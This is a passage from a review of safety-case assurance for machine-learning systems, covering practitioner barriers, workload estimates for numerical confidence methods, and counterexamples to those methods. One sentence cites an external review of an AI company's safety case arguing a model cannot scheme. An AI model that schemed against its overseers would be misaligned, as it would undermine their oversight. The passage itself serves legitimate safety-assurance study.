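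Reconstructing the history afterwards is slow. One participant joked that they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". The tools could show that somebody had added a field to the data, but not why. Data from outside the company can be worse, because participants often found promising datasets with incomplete documentation. Some would refuse to use them until their origin was clear, while one said they might experiment with such a dataset anyway to see whether it helped.

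For the pedestrian detector, this affects the argument step from item 1 to claim A. An assessor who wants to know whether the test images cover rural roads at dusk needs to know who collected them, where and when, and how the labellers treated partly hidden pedestrians. Even if a contract obliges the supplier to hand over a test report, the assessor cannot recover labelling decisions that nobody wrote down, and then has to lower their confidence or pay for new data.

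### The gap between safety engineers and machine-learning engineers

Judging that same step requires knowledge of both safety engineering and machine learning. A safety engineer knows which failures are dangerous and what an assessor will expect to see. A machine-learning engineer knows how the team chose the training data and which changes to the data might alter the network's behaviour. A safety engineer who lacks machine-learning knowledge may accept a good detection rate without asking about the images, and a machine-learning engineer who lacks safety knowledge may improve the average rate without asking which misses are dangerous.

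Saeeda and Abraham report that ownership was fragmented and that the teams responsible for requirements, data and safety were repeatedly misaligned. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI but often lack the training to put it into practice. Some companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare formally required fairness tests but assigned nobody with the expertise to run them. A carmaker could make the same mistake by giving its safety department responsibility for a neural network that nobody there understands.

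Safety engineers also cannot easily rely on their usual standards. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents generally agreed that current standards reach their limits in highly automated systems. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill part of this gap for cars, but most participants in the Chalmers thesis were only generally familiar with it and had no practical experience with it, so the interviewers began with a short presentation.

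No study measured the gap directly, for example by testing what each group knows about the other's work. The two car studies also cover opposite sides of the gap. Nine of the eighteen people interviewed for the thesis worked in system or functional safety, and none was listed as a machine-learning engineer. None of the sixteen job titles in Saeeda and Abraham's study mentions safety, so participants who describe safety work as lagging behind development are mostly describing other people's work.

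The division of labour can fail even where people have the right skills. One of Wang and Groth's participants recalled that the technical team expected the lawyers to review certain procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical team had control of those procedures. Some companies relied on an informal go-between who translated legal requirements into engineering tasks. A similar role might help safety and machine-learning engineers, but these go-betweens already had heavy workloads, and a company with only one would have a bottleneck. In the thesis, an experienced safety engineer warns that attempts to introduce quality work without management's support almost always burn people out.

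### Which barriers recur

The table shows where the main barriers are reported outside Diemert's interviews, but not how serious each one was.

| Barrier | Safety engineering in general | Teams that build AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | Törner and Öhman; five companies in Stålhane and Myklebust | Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld; Wang and Groth |
| Scarce skills or training | Törner and Öhman; Cheng and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
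| Keeping up with changes | Cheng and colleagues; Stålhane and Myklebust | Saeeda and Abraham; Deng and colleagues |
| Missing or unsuitable tools | Cheng and colleagues; Gleirscher and Nyokabi, on the survey of 97 | Wang and Groth; Deng and colleagues |
| Incomplete information | Törner and Öhman; Cheng and colleagues | Wang and Groth |
| Unclear ownership | Not a main finding | Wang and Groth; Saeeda and Abraham; Deng and colleagues |

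Studies 18 years apart have reported extra work and scarce skills, so these problems are probably not peculiar to Diemert's contacts. But the samples are not fully independent. Törner and Öhman's study, the thesis, and Saeeda and Abraham's study all come from Chalmers and draw largely on the Swedish car industry, and 13 of Stålhane and Myklebust's 17 companies were Norwegian or Swedish. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect Scandinavian practice.

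Most of these barriers existed before AI. Machine learning also lets a system's behaviour change when nobody has rewritten its requirements, and makes much of the evidence depend on data whose history may be lost. Unclear ownership features more in the AI studies, probably because the work involves more professions. At most two of Diemert's participants mentioned reassessment after a change, but it ranked second in Cheng and colleagues' study and is central to Saeeda and Abraham's. This supports treating reassessment as a major barrier for teams that retrain their models often.

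The studies disagree most clearly about tools. Two or fewer of Diemert's participants mentioned missing tools, but Cheng and colleagues name them as one of three main sources of difficulty. Differences in the tasks explain much of this disagreement. A reviewer can raise a doubt about one claim with pencil and paper, but an engineer needs software to find every claim affected by a new camera in a case with hundreds of elements. If more teams adopted numerical methods or reassessed after every retraining, missing tools would probably rank higher among the barriers in Diemert's study too.

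Use of numbers may also be slightly more common than Diemert's interviews suggest. Three of the 17 companies Stålhane and Myklebust studied had begun to require a probability for each claim and argument, to show how strongly people believed it. Stålhane and Myklebust note that the Dempster-Shafer method can combine such values, but the companies may be collecting them without combining them.

The AI studies differ on whether companies reward careful documentation. Wang and Groth's participants described data quality work as largely invisible in performance reviews and project schedules. Deng and colleagues found several recent studies in which good documentation counted towards some employees' performance targets, and this kept people documenting despite the labour involved. Companies can evidently change this incentive.

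### Hours spent and safety gained

None of these researchers recorded how long anyone worked, so "more work" could mean an afternoon or several months, and an engineer who has never tried a method can only guess. To measure the difference, researchers would have to ask teams to log their hours, preferably while different teams assessed the same safety case with different methods. The guesses still matter for adoption, because a manager who believes that an assessment will delay the release may refuse to pay for it, even if the belief is wrong.

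Interviews about compliance are also limited because people may not want to admit to shortcuts. Wang and Groth tried to reduce this problem by promising anonymity and asking how participants' teams would handle hypothetical situations. They still caution that they recorded participants' perceptions and could not inspect their systems.

Opinions are an even weaker guide to safety, because serious accidents are rare and a team that assessed its confidence never sees how the same project would have gone without the assessment. Gleirscher and Nyokabi searched for published empirical studies of whether current safety practices prevent or reduce the contribution of software and control systems to hazards, and found none. More interviews would not fill that gap, but researchers mostly conduct interviews. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only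 two included a controlled experiment. Saeeda and Abraham call for studies that follow projects over several years and estimate what postponed work on requirements eventually costs.

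## How the numerical methods work and how many hours they take

None of the studies in the previous section recorded working hours, so the best available estimate of the workload comes from counting decisions. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) worked out how many choices an engineer has to make under three numerical methods and how long those choices might take. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this. Their analysis applies to any safety case drawn as a tree of claims and evidence, including one for a pedestrian detector, though nothing in it is specific to AI.

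In all three methods, software calculates upwards from the evidence items to the top claim almost instantly, so the human work is choosing the inputs.

### The Bayesian network method

Hobbs and Lloyd published the version of the Bayesian network method that Diemert and Weber analysed in 2012. An engineer first gives each evidence item a belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). For each argument step, the engineer then chooses AND if the claim needs all its supports, or OR if any one is enough. The engineer also gives each support a link weight. In an AND step, this is the proportion of belief in the upper claim that is lost if that support alone is false. Finally, the engineer sets the leakage, which in an AND step is the doubt that remains even when every support is true. The calculation is called a noisy AND because the weights and leakage soften the strict logical AND.

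Suppose the image tests and the braking trials support claim A, that the car detects pedestrians in time to brake. The engineer assigns each support a belief of 0.9 and sets the leakage to 0.05. The method treats the two supports as independent, so the probability that both are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table shows the four combinations of sound and unsound supports and how much belief in claim A each one leaves.

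| Image tests | Braking trials | Probability | Belief in claim A with weights of 1 | Belief in claim A with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sound | Unsound | 0.09 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Unsound | Sound | 0.09 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Unsound | Unsound | 0.01 | 0 | 0.2375 |

Multiplying each belief by its probability and adding the results gives about 0.77 with weights of 1 and 0.86 with weights of 0.5. A shorter formula gives the same answers. If *b* is the belief in a support, *w* its weight and *k* the leakage, belief in the upper claim is

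(1 − *k*) × (1 − *w*₁(1 − *b*₁)) × (1 − *w*₂(1 − *b*₂)).

In the formula, halving a weight has the same effect as halving the doubt about that support. A team could therefore raise belief in claim A from 0.77 to 0.86 either by doing enough further testing to lift both supports from 0.9 to 0.95, or by halving both weights without any further testing. The leakage has a smaller effect in this example. Doubling it to 0.10 lowers belief in A from 0.77 to 0.73.

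Hobbs and Lloyd's own example can be used to check the formula. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) rebuilt part of it in a Bayesian network tool. The claim in this part is that a safety manual gives application developers the information they need. Its three supports are that the manual defines the constraints on development, the scope of the product and the state in which the system is safe. Hobbs and Lloyd's table for this step implies weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 and no leakage, and the formula reproduces all eight of its rows. Hobbs and Lloyd assigned the supports belief values of 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the formula gives 0.88 × 0.92 × 1 = 0.8096, which matches the 80.96% that Graydon and Holloway's tool returned.

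With the same beliefs, the answer would be 0.64 if every weight were 1 and 0.87 if every weight were one third. An engineer therefore needs a good reason for choosing the weights, and Graydon and Holloway point out that Hobbs and Lloyd identify no way to obtain either the weights or the leakage. They also found the example hard to interpret. Belief in the claim can still be as high as 0.2 when the manual fails to define a safe state, and they could not tell how much belief developers would need before going ahead.

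Hobbs later gave Diemert a question to help with AND steps, which asks how much belief in the claim above would fall if this one support were false and everything else were perfect. The question makes clear what a weight means, but an engineer might readily answer "a lot" for the braking trials and still have no grounds for choosing 0.8 over 0.6.

Weights already save labour. Without them, the engineer would have to fill in a whole table for each step, and the table doubles in length with each additional support. With five supports, the table has 32 rows, whereas a noisy AND needs only five weights and a leakage value. Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, used noisy OR steps in a diagnostic network and noted the same large reduction in parameters.

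### The Dempster-Shafer method

A belief of 0.5 in a Bayesian network can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any evidence. The Dempster-Shafer method distinguishes these two cases. Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, developed the version that Diemert and Weber analysed. For each item of evidence, an engineer chooses a "decision", on a five-grade scale from rejectable to acceptable, and a "confidence", on a five-grade scale from none to complete. After reading a favourable report on a very short series of braking trials, the engineer could choose a high decision and a middling confidence. The method does not allow some pairs, such as fully acceptable with no confidence, because a firm decision needs supporting evidence.

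Software then turns the grades into numbers, and the spacing between those numbers is a judgement. Diemert recounts an earlier survey by Cyra and Górski in which the distance between "high" and "very high" confidence, based on participants' answers, differed from the distance between "very high" and "for sure".

For each step of the argument, the engineer chooses one of four ways to combine the supports. A simple step has one support, a conjunction needs all of its supports, and a disjunction needs at least one. In a hybrid step, each support gives some reason to believe the claim, and together they give a stronger reason. The image tests and braking trials probably fit a hybrid step better than a conjunction.

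Each support then needs a forward parameter, for how much it favours the upper claim if true, and a reverse parameter, for how much it counts against the claim if false. The step also needs a forward and a reverse parameter for the supports taken together. A step with two supports takes seven decisions, compared with four in the Bayesian network method.

The additional parameters let an engineer record that failed braking trials would weaken claim A more than successful trials would strengthen it. They help little if the engineer can't make such distinctions. Diemert found that when the forward and reverse parameters are all 1, a conjunction gives the same result as a noisy AND with weights of 1. Idmessaoud and colleagues describe a purely qualitative alternative to their calculation, which suggests that they saw a use for the structure without the numbers.

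### Certus

Certus lets engineers use words for most of these inputs. The first version, described in *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025), had seven levels of confidence, from "zero" to "certain". The 2026 version has nine levels of belief: reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. "Low" used to mean little confidence and now means belief slightly above uncertainty, so a team that keeps old assessments has to note which scale each one uses.

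Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range of values with gradual boundaries. In the 2025 example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as "high", and values a little outside that range count partly. An engineer can ignore these details and write that the braking trials are "high".

Certus offers ready-made rules for combining levels. One takes the lowest level among the supports, another takes the highest, and a third, called FUSE, takes roughly the average. In the 2025 version, FUSE scored the seven levels from 0 to 6, averaged the scores and rounded down, so "medium" (3) and "very low" (1) produced "low" (2).

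Engineers can also write their own rules. Diemert and Weber's worked example is an adaptive cruise control that, when switched off, must not interfere with the car. They let an inspection of the source code contribute at most "high" confidence, because they thought even a good inspection could not justify more on its own. An assessor can challenge that rule without knowing probability theory, which is an advantage over a numerical weight such as 0.7.

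The method still relies on judgement, however. In Diemert's dissertation, the same code inspection contributes at most "low". Part of the difference comes from the change of scale, but neither version bases the limit on data about how often inspections miss faults.

Under the dissertation's method, teams also set the level of belief required for release before they assess the evidence. Otherwise, someone under pressure could choose a threshold just below the result. In the cruise control example, the threshold is "very high" but the result for the top claim is "uncertain", so the system is not ready for release.

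### Inputs for the small safety case

The table applies Diemert and Weber's counting rules to the pedestrian example, which has four evidence items and four argument steps. In the middle column, the engineer sets every input by hand. In the right-hand column, software supplies default weights and parameters, and the engineer only assigns values to the evidence and picks a combination rule for each step.

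| Method | Decisions with everything set by hand | Decisions with defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 19 | 8 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 34 | 12 |
| Certus | 832 | 8 |

Most of the 832 decisions come from the top claim. It has three supports, each with nine possible levels, so a rule that lists every combination needs 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 lines. Certus depends on shortcuts to avoid this work. For example, "take the lowest level" covers all 729 cases in one decision.

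### Published sizes of safety cases

Real safety cases are much larger than this one. Diemert and Weber collected the sizes of six published arguments that use defeaters. The last column includes the markers for unresolved doubts.

| Safety or assurance case | Claims | Evidence items | Defeaters | All elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider | 146 | 70 | 105 | 330 |
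| First argument from a 2020 experience report | 184 | 147 | 153 | 503 |
| Second argument from the same report | 188 | 144 | 130 | 490 |
| Third argument from the same report | 94 | 81 | 79 | 261 |
| Trust in pipeline inspection results | 142 | 165 | 45 | 352 |
| Demonstration case for a medical ventilator | 113 | 54 | 81 | 285 |

The six cases average 370 elements. All six have ties to Diemert, whose frequent co-author Joyce helped write the reports on the first five and whose employer published the sixth. Other teams may divide their arguments into larger parts or leave out defeaters, and so have fewer inputs to choose.

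Some numerical methods would enlarge the safety case before any calculation begins. Graydon and Holloway examined a proposal by Nair and colleagues to give every link between an evidence item and a claim its own confidence argument, built from a standard pattern. Each argument needs at least 51 elements, so a safety case with 132 evidence items would gain more than 6,700. Nair and colleagues built software that draws the elements automatically, but people still have to supply the information in them.

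### From decisions to hours

Diemert and Weber's model calculates the total number of decisions as *Cp* + *Ev*, where *C* is the number of argument steps, *p* the decisions per step, *E* the number of evidence items and *v* the decisions per item.

From the six published cases, they settled on a typical argument of about 357 elements, with 226 steps and 132 evidence items. They treat unanswered defeaters as evidence items and the others as steps. Each step has 1.72 supports on average. In the Bayesian network method, a step needs one weight for each support, a leakage value and a choice between AND and OR, or 3.72 decisions on average. The steps take 839 decisions and the evidence another 132, for a total of 971. (The products use unrounded counts.)

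This is the worst case, in which the software offers no help. For the average case, Diemert and Weber assume that the defaults are good enough for 80% of steps, each of which then needs only one decision. The average step takes 0.2 × 3.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.54 decisions, so the steps need 348 decisions and the total falls to 480.

The time estimate allows 30 seconds for each decision about a step and 5 minutes for each decision about an evidence item. The 348 step decisions then take about 3 hours and the 132 evidence decisions about 11 hours, or about 14 hours in total. The table gives the published results for all three methods.

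| Method | Worst-case decisions | Average-case decisions | Average-case hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Fourteen hours is less than two working days. If that figure were right, the extra work that practitioners named as a barrier would take a small fraction of the time needed to write a safety case.

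### Weak points in the model

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they chose the times by intuition, and they describe the results as rough illustrations. The 80% figure has slightly more evidence behind it, because 21% of the steps where Diemert applied Certus needed a custom rule. But those trials covered only Certus, and the default weights in a Bayesian network might suit fewer steps.

Several details in the paper are also wrong or inconsistent, including the formula for the number of claims in the model. The paper gives *n*ʰ − 1, where *n* is the number of supports for each claim and *h* is the number of levels. A full tree has 1 + *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ʰ⁻¹ claims, which equals (*n*ʰ − 1)/(*n* − 1), so the paper's formula is correct only when *n* is 2. For a tree with three levels and three supports for each claim, the paper's formula gives 26 claims instead of 13.

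This error matters little, because Diemert and Weber adjusted *n* until the totals matched the published cases. One can also count the decisions without assuming a particular tree shape. In a tree, every element except the top claim supports exactly one claim, so 226 claims and 132 evidence items have 357 links between them. The Bayesian network method needs one weight for each link, two settings for each step and one belief for each evidence item. This makes 357 + 452 + 132 = 941 decisions, 3% below the published 971. The same calculation gives 1,656 for the Dempster-Shafer method instead of 1,716.

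The average number of supports is a poor guide to the worst case for Certus, though, because each additional support makes a complete rule nine times longer. One step with five supports would need 59,049 lines, nearly six times the published total for the whole safety case. The paper reports 270 hours for this worst case, but its stated assumptions give about 93 hours.

The paper also mistakenly sets the default leakage to 1. In a noisy AND, this would multiply every result by zero, so no evidence could ever support the top claim. A sensible default would be at or near 0. The mistake doesn't affect the number of decisions, but a programmer who copied it would produce a useless tool.

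Diemert and Weber invented Certus, and the paper discloses that Diemert works for Critical Systems Labs, a Vancouver company that develops commercial tools for managing assurance cases. Certus has the lowest average-case figure, but its lead over the Bayesian network method comes entirely from one assumption. Diemert and Weber count one decision per support for a custom Certus rule, and two more than that for a custom Bayesian step. In one rule from the cruise control example, the top claim takes the confidence of one branch of the argument if the other branch is at least "high", and the lower of the two otherwise. Writing this rule involves choosing a threshold, a branch to follow and a fallback, which is at least three decisions for two supports. If custom rules took as many decisions as custom Bayesian steps, both methods would need 480.

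The estimate for Certus has also changed. Diemert's dissertation, published a month earlier, gave 416 decisions and 24 hours for the average case. The later figures of 390 decisions and 13 hours follow from the stated assumptions, so they look like corrections. But the 11-hour change is much larger than Certus's one-hour advantage over the Bayesian network method.

### Changing the assumptions

The comparison with the Dempster-Shafer method depends on how the model estimates the time spent on evidence. That method needs two values for each item of evidence, and Diemert and Weber allow 5 minutes for each value. But most of that time is presumably spent reading the test report, and an engineer who has read it once can choose both values. Allowing 5 minutes per item instead of per value reduces the Dempster-Shafer estimate from 26 hours to 15.

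Five minutes is also a short time to check the kind of evidence machine learning produces. For the pedestrian detector's image tests, an assessor may have to contact several teams to trace the data, as people in the earlier interviews did. Many other items are quick to check, such as whether the right person approved a document, but a few slow ones raise the average a lot. If one item in nineteen takes an eight-hour day and the others take 5 minutes each, the average is 30 minutes.

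The next table shows the average case recalculated at 30 minutes per item. It then shows the total if three assessors each do the whole assessment, a natural precaution when experts disagree about the inputs, and the total if all three repeat it for each of twelve monthly releases.

| Assumptions | Bayesian network | Dempster-Shafer | Certus |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 14 hours | 26 hours | 13 hours |
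| 5 minutes for each evidence item | 14 hours | 15 hours | 13 hours |
| 30 minutes for each evidence item | 69 hours | 70 hours | 68 hours |
| 30 minutes, three assessors | 206 hours | 209 hours | 204 hours |
| 30 minutes, three assessors, twelve releases | 2,480 hours | 2,510 hours | 2,450 hours |

The hours in the last row amount to more than 60 weeks of work at 40 hours a week, so the carmaker would need more than one full-time engineer to assess confidence in this one system. That figure excludes the meetings in which three assessors resolve their disagreements, and the time needed to learn the method or explain the result to managers.

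These figures are no better founded than the published ones, since nobody has measured the 30 minutes either. They show that the choice of method has little effect on the total. Within each of the last three rows, the methods differ by less than 3%, while the assumptions about evidence, assessors and releases change the estimate from two days to more than a year.

### Where the time goes

In Diemert and Weber's average case, judging evidence takes about 80% of the time under the Bayesian network method and about 85% under the other two. Better defaults remove 491 of the 971 decisions in the Bayesian network method but save only 4 of the 18 hours, because the decisions they remove are quick to make.

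This conclusion depends on the assumption that an engineer can choose a link weight in 30 seconds. Someone who has to defend the weight to a regulator may need much longer. If each evidence item takes 5 minutes, step decisions would take half the total time at just under 2 minutes each, and 29 of 40 hours at 5 minutes each. If each evidence item takes 30 minutes, step decisions would take more than half the time only if each lasted more than 11 minutes. Evidence probably takes more time than step decisions for most teams, but the steps could take longer for a team that argues over every weight.

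The model also doesn't separate the work a numerical method adds from the work a careful reviewer would do anyway. A reviewer who never calculates anything still has to read the image test report and decide whether to believe it. For a team that already does this thoroughly, the Bayesian network method adds the 3 hours of step decisions and the time it takes to turn each existing judgement into a number. A team whose reviews mostly catch typing errors would need nearly the full 14 or 69 extra hours, but it would need most of that time to examine the evidence properly under a qualitative method too.

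For AI systems, repeating the assessment is likely to take the most hours. Under the Certus procedure, a team revisits the combination rules only when the argument itself changes, but must assess any new evidence. Reusing earlier judgements about evidence after each retraining would save far more time than reusing the rules, which account for few of the hours. If each new model version affected only a quarter of the evidence items, one assessor taking 30 minutes per item would need about 200 hours a year, compared with 825 for repeating everything. The team would first have to identify the affected items, and fewer than half of the companies in Stålhane and Myklebust's interviews kept the records needed to do so.

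Certus can also recalculate belief automatically from files and measurements. In the cruise control example, belief in the code inspection is "very high" if the inspection report exists and "reject" if it does not. Another rule raises belief in a defeater when the number of suspicious field reports passes a warning level. With rules like these, monthly reassessment would take almost no time. But the first rule checks only that a report exists, and a carmaker's test system will produce a detection report for every retrained network, including one that has become worse at recognising children. To catch that, the team would have to write a rule about the results or have somebody read the report.

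## Tests of whether a calculated confidence can be trusted

Most of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed suspected that a calculated confidence means little. If they were right, Diemert and Weber's 14 hours would have been wasted. Graydon and Holloway had already tested that suspicion in 2016 and published a journal version in 2017. They collected twelve proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. The worked examples concerned conventional systems, such as an airport X-ray machine and engine software, but the results also apply to AI because a team assessing a neural network would use the same arithmetic.

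For each proposal, Graydon and Holloway first tried to recalculate the inventors' own example. They then changed the example in a way that ought to affect confidence, keeping the inventors' weights and rules where possible so that nobody could blame the outcome on unsuitable settings. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. The other three avoided this criticism without passing a test. Two had no example that anyone could recalculate, and Graydon and Holloway could not turn the safety-manual example for Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network method into a convincing test.

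### Twenty-one hazards and one bad proof

In Ayoub and colleagues' Dempster-Shafer method, an assessor divides a total of 1 among the sufficiency of an evidence item, its insufficiency and the remaining uncertainty. In their example, the top claim is that a team has dealt with two hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended the example to 21 hazards. They supported each of the first 20 with a formal proof rated 0.8 for sufficiency, and the last with other evidence whose sufficiency came to 0.815. The method averages sufficiency across the hazards, so the top claim's sufficiency is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

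Next they supposed that someone had typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so its proof did not show what it was meant to. The rating for that proof drops to 0.05, and the rating for the top claim becomes (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues gave no exact pass mark, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes, even though the top claim is that the team has dealt with *all* the hazards and the team has almost no grounds to believe it has dealt with hazard 20.

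Evidence of actual danger has only slightly more effect on the top claim. In another variant, all the proofs are good but operating records show hazard 21 occurring far more often than its limit allows. Sufficiency falls from 0.815 to 0.326 for that hazard but only from 0.801 to 0.777 for the top claim, so a manager who saw only the top figure would have no reason to investigate.

Graydon and Holloway also merged hazards 1 to 19 into a single hazard, leaving three in total, and reported that the bad proof reduced the top claim to 0.079. This is an arithmetic slip, since they divided the sum of the three ratings by 21 instead of 3. The correct average is 0.555. This figure still supports the complaint, because relabelling the hazards lowers confidence from 0.765 to 0.555 without any change to the system. But the effect is much smaller than they reported, and the argument would probably pass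 the informal test both before and after the relabelling.

### A hazard list that nobody believes

The second counterexample concerns one argument step in a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues. The step goes from "hazards A and B have been eliminated" to "the system is safe", which follows only if the system has no other significant hazards. Zhao and colleagues were 90% confident that A and B had been eliminated and 85% confident that there were no other significant hazards, and their network returned 89.46% confidence in safety.

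Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the hazard list. Raising it to 99.9% gave 89.996% confidence in safety, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.404%. All three results fit the formula 0.9 × (1 − 0.04*d*), where *d* is the doubt about the list, so even total distrust removes only 4% of the original confidence. An assessor who was almost certain that the team had missed a hazard would still report 86% confidence in safety. Zhao and colleagues had called the table behind this step "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it in practice.

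Other methods failed in the opposite direction. Cyra and Górski's method multiplies beliefs, so small doubts accumulate. It returned "very low" confidence in safety given certainty about four hazards, very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. It returned the same answer given certainty about nineteen hazards and almost no support for the twentieth. A questionnaire by Nair and colleagues failed in a third way. It includes a question about whether information on staff competence exists, so records proving that the staff are incompetent would count as a yes.

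### Illustrations in place of experiments

A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might still work well on ordinary safety cases, but their main complaint is that hardly anyone had tried to find out. Most inventors had applied their method to one example, obtained a believable number and done no further testing.

They found two exceptions. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge how strongly short arguments supported their conclusions. When the students judged the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the verbal scale, where one step is the distance from "high" to "very high". The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, which is about as much as the students' own answers varied. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same answers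 to tune the method, the papers don't mention a check on fresh data, and the students might have been wrong.

Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation of their method. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight were neutral. People tend to be polite about a presentation they have just watched, and none of these experts had data on the method's accuracy.

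Recent work still relies on illustrations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) sets out rules for using subjective logic to calculate confidence across a whole argument, and demonstrates them on one simple example.

### Checking the logic before calculating

Rushby (2017) suggested that the methods had failed because they treat a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic that connects it. This is a little unfair to Ayoub and to Cyra and Górski, whose methods do distinguish several types of argument step. But it fits the bad proof well, because the top claim required every hazard to be under control and an average cannot represent that requirement.

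This is why Assurance 2.0 puts soundness before calculation. Each claim must follow from the claims below it, and the team must have answered every defeater or shown that the remaining risk is negligible. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) then gives several rules for combining confidence, depending on how the lower claims are related. The table applies them to two claims with confidence 0.95 and 0.90 (doubts of 0.05 and 0.10).

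| Relation between the two claims | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.855 |
| Both needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 0.85 |
| Separate grounds for the same claim, independent | Multiply the doubts | 0.995 |
| Separate grounds for the same claim, dependence unknown | Take the higher confidence | At least 0.95 |
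| Each covers half of the possible conditions | Average | 0.925 |

The two rules for unknown dependence are Fréchet bounds, the lowest and highest values a combined probability can take when nobody knows how its parts are related. If both claims are needed, confidence is lowest when the two doubts never coincide, because together they remove 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and leave 0.85. It is highest when the smaller doubt lies entirely inside the larger one, which leaves 0.90.

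With only two claims, the choice between the first two rules hardly matters. With twenty claims at 0.95 each, multiplying the confidences gives 0.36 and adding the doubts gives 0. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the value for the top claim is always very low, whatever the argument. They keep multiplication for sequences in which people have judged each claim assuming the earlier ones hold.

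Multiplying the doubts is the most generous rule and relies most on the claims being independent. In an example with two claims at 49% confidence each, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate a combined confidence of 74% if the claims are independent, but anywhere from 49% to 98% if they are not. For the pedestrian detector, image tests and track trials examine the same neural network and may miss the same kind of pedestrian. A cautious team would then use a confidence of 0.95 rather than 0.995, which leaves ten times as much doubt.

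Finally, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in a "sideclaim", a statement that the step itself is justified. In Zhao's example, the sideclaim is that the hazard list is complete.

### Whether the reply holds

The reply works for the hazard list. Confidence in safety is 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%, and it drops to 0.09% if confidence in the list falls to 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.009% because they misquote the input as 0.01%. They add that nobody would have accepted such a list as complete.

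Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim can make the result too low, however. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then assume 90% confidence in that independence, which lowers the result to about 89.5%, less than testing gives alone. But even if the methods overlap completely, the tests still justify 95%, so the combined figure should be at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

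The counterexample with the bad proof is harder to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a weighted average when the lower claims cover different hazards, and with equal weights this gives 0.765, the same as Ayoub's method. They acknowledge that their rules are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many, but argue that an assessor would have rejected the claim about hazard 20 as false before reaching the calculation. In their revised report of March 2026, they still maintain that the counterexamples do not affect the method.

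That defence works if somebody has noticed the wrong premises, but it then relies entirely on the logical check, which a team using Ayoub's method could also carry out. If nobody has noticed, the proof keeps its rating of 0.8 and no calculation will reveal the mistake. Claims that an assessor accepts with some unease fall between these two cases. One claim at 0.60 among nineteen at 0.95 lowers the average only from 0.95 to 0.93, so people have to look at the separate values to find it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the older, stricter rules as an additional warning.

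Averaging also overstates confidence that a system controls every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as the probability that it is true. The probability that a system controls every hazard cannot exceed the probability that it controls the most doubtful one, which is 0.05 in this example. An average is correct when only one condition applies at a time. Suppose 80% of drives are on dry roads, where confidence in the pedestrian detector is 0.95, and 20% are on wet roads, where it is 0.50. The weighted average, 0.86, is the confidence that the detector will cope on a randomly chosen drive, but confidence that it will cope on both kinds of road is at most 0.50.

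Checking the logic first is sensible, and it would have stopped the worst decisions in Graydon and Holloway's examples, but it gives little reason to trust the confidence calculated afterwards. It also takes considerable work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two reviewers checking every element of an AI company's argument for logical validity. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters. A team using Assurance 2.0 would have to deal with any such problem before calculating confidence.

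### A model built to pass the counterexamples

In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) calculate a lower limit for belief by counting only the situation in which all the lower claims are true and the inference is sound. This avoids having to guess how safe the system would be if a necessary claim were false, which is the guess that went wrong in Zhao's network. They tested the model on a safety case adapted from Graydon and Holloway.

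| Version of the safety case | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| Two hazards, both supported | 0.81 |
| Two hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.08 |
| Twenty hazards, all supported | 0.56 |
| Twenty hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| Twenty hazards, evidence against one | 0.057 |
| Twenty hazards, hazard list distrusted | 0.063 |

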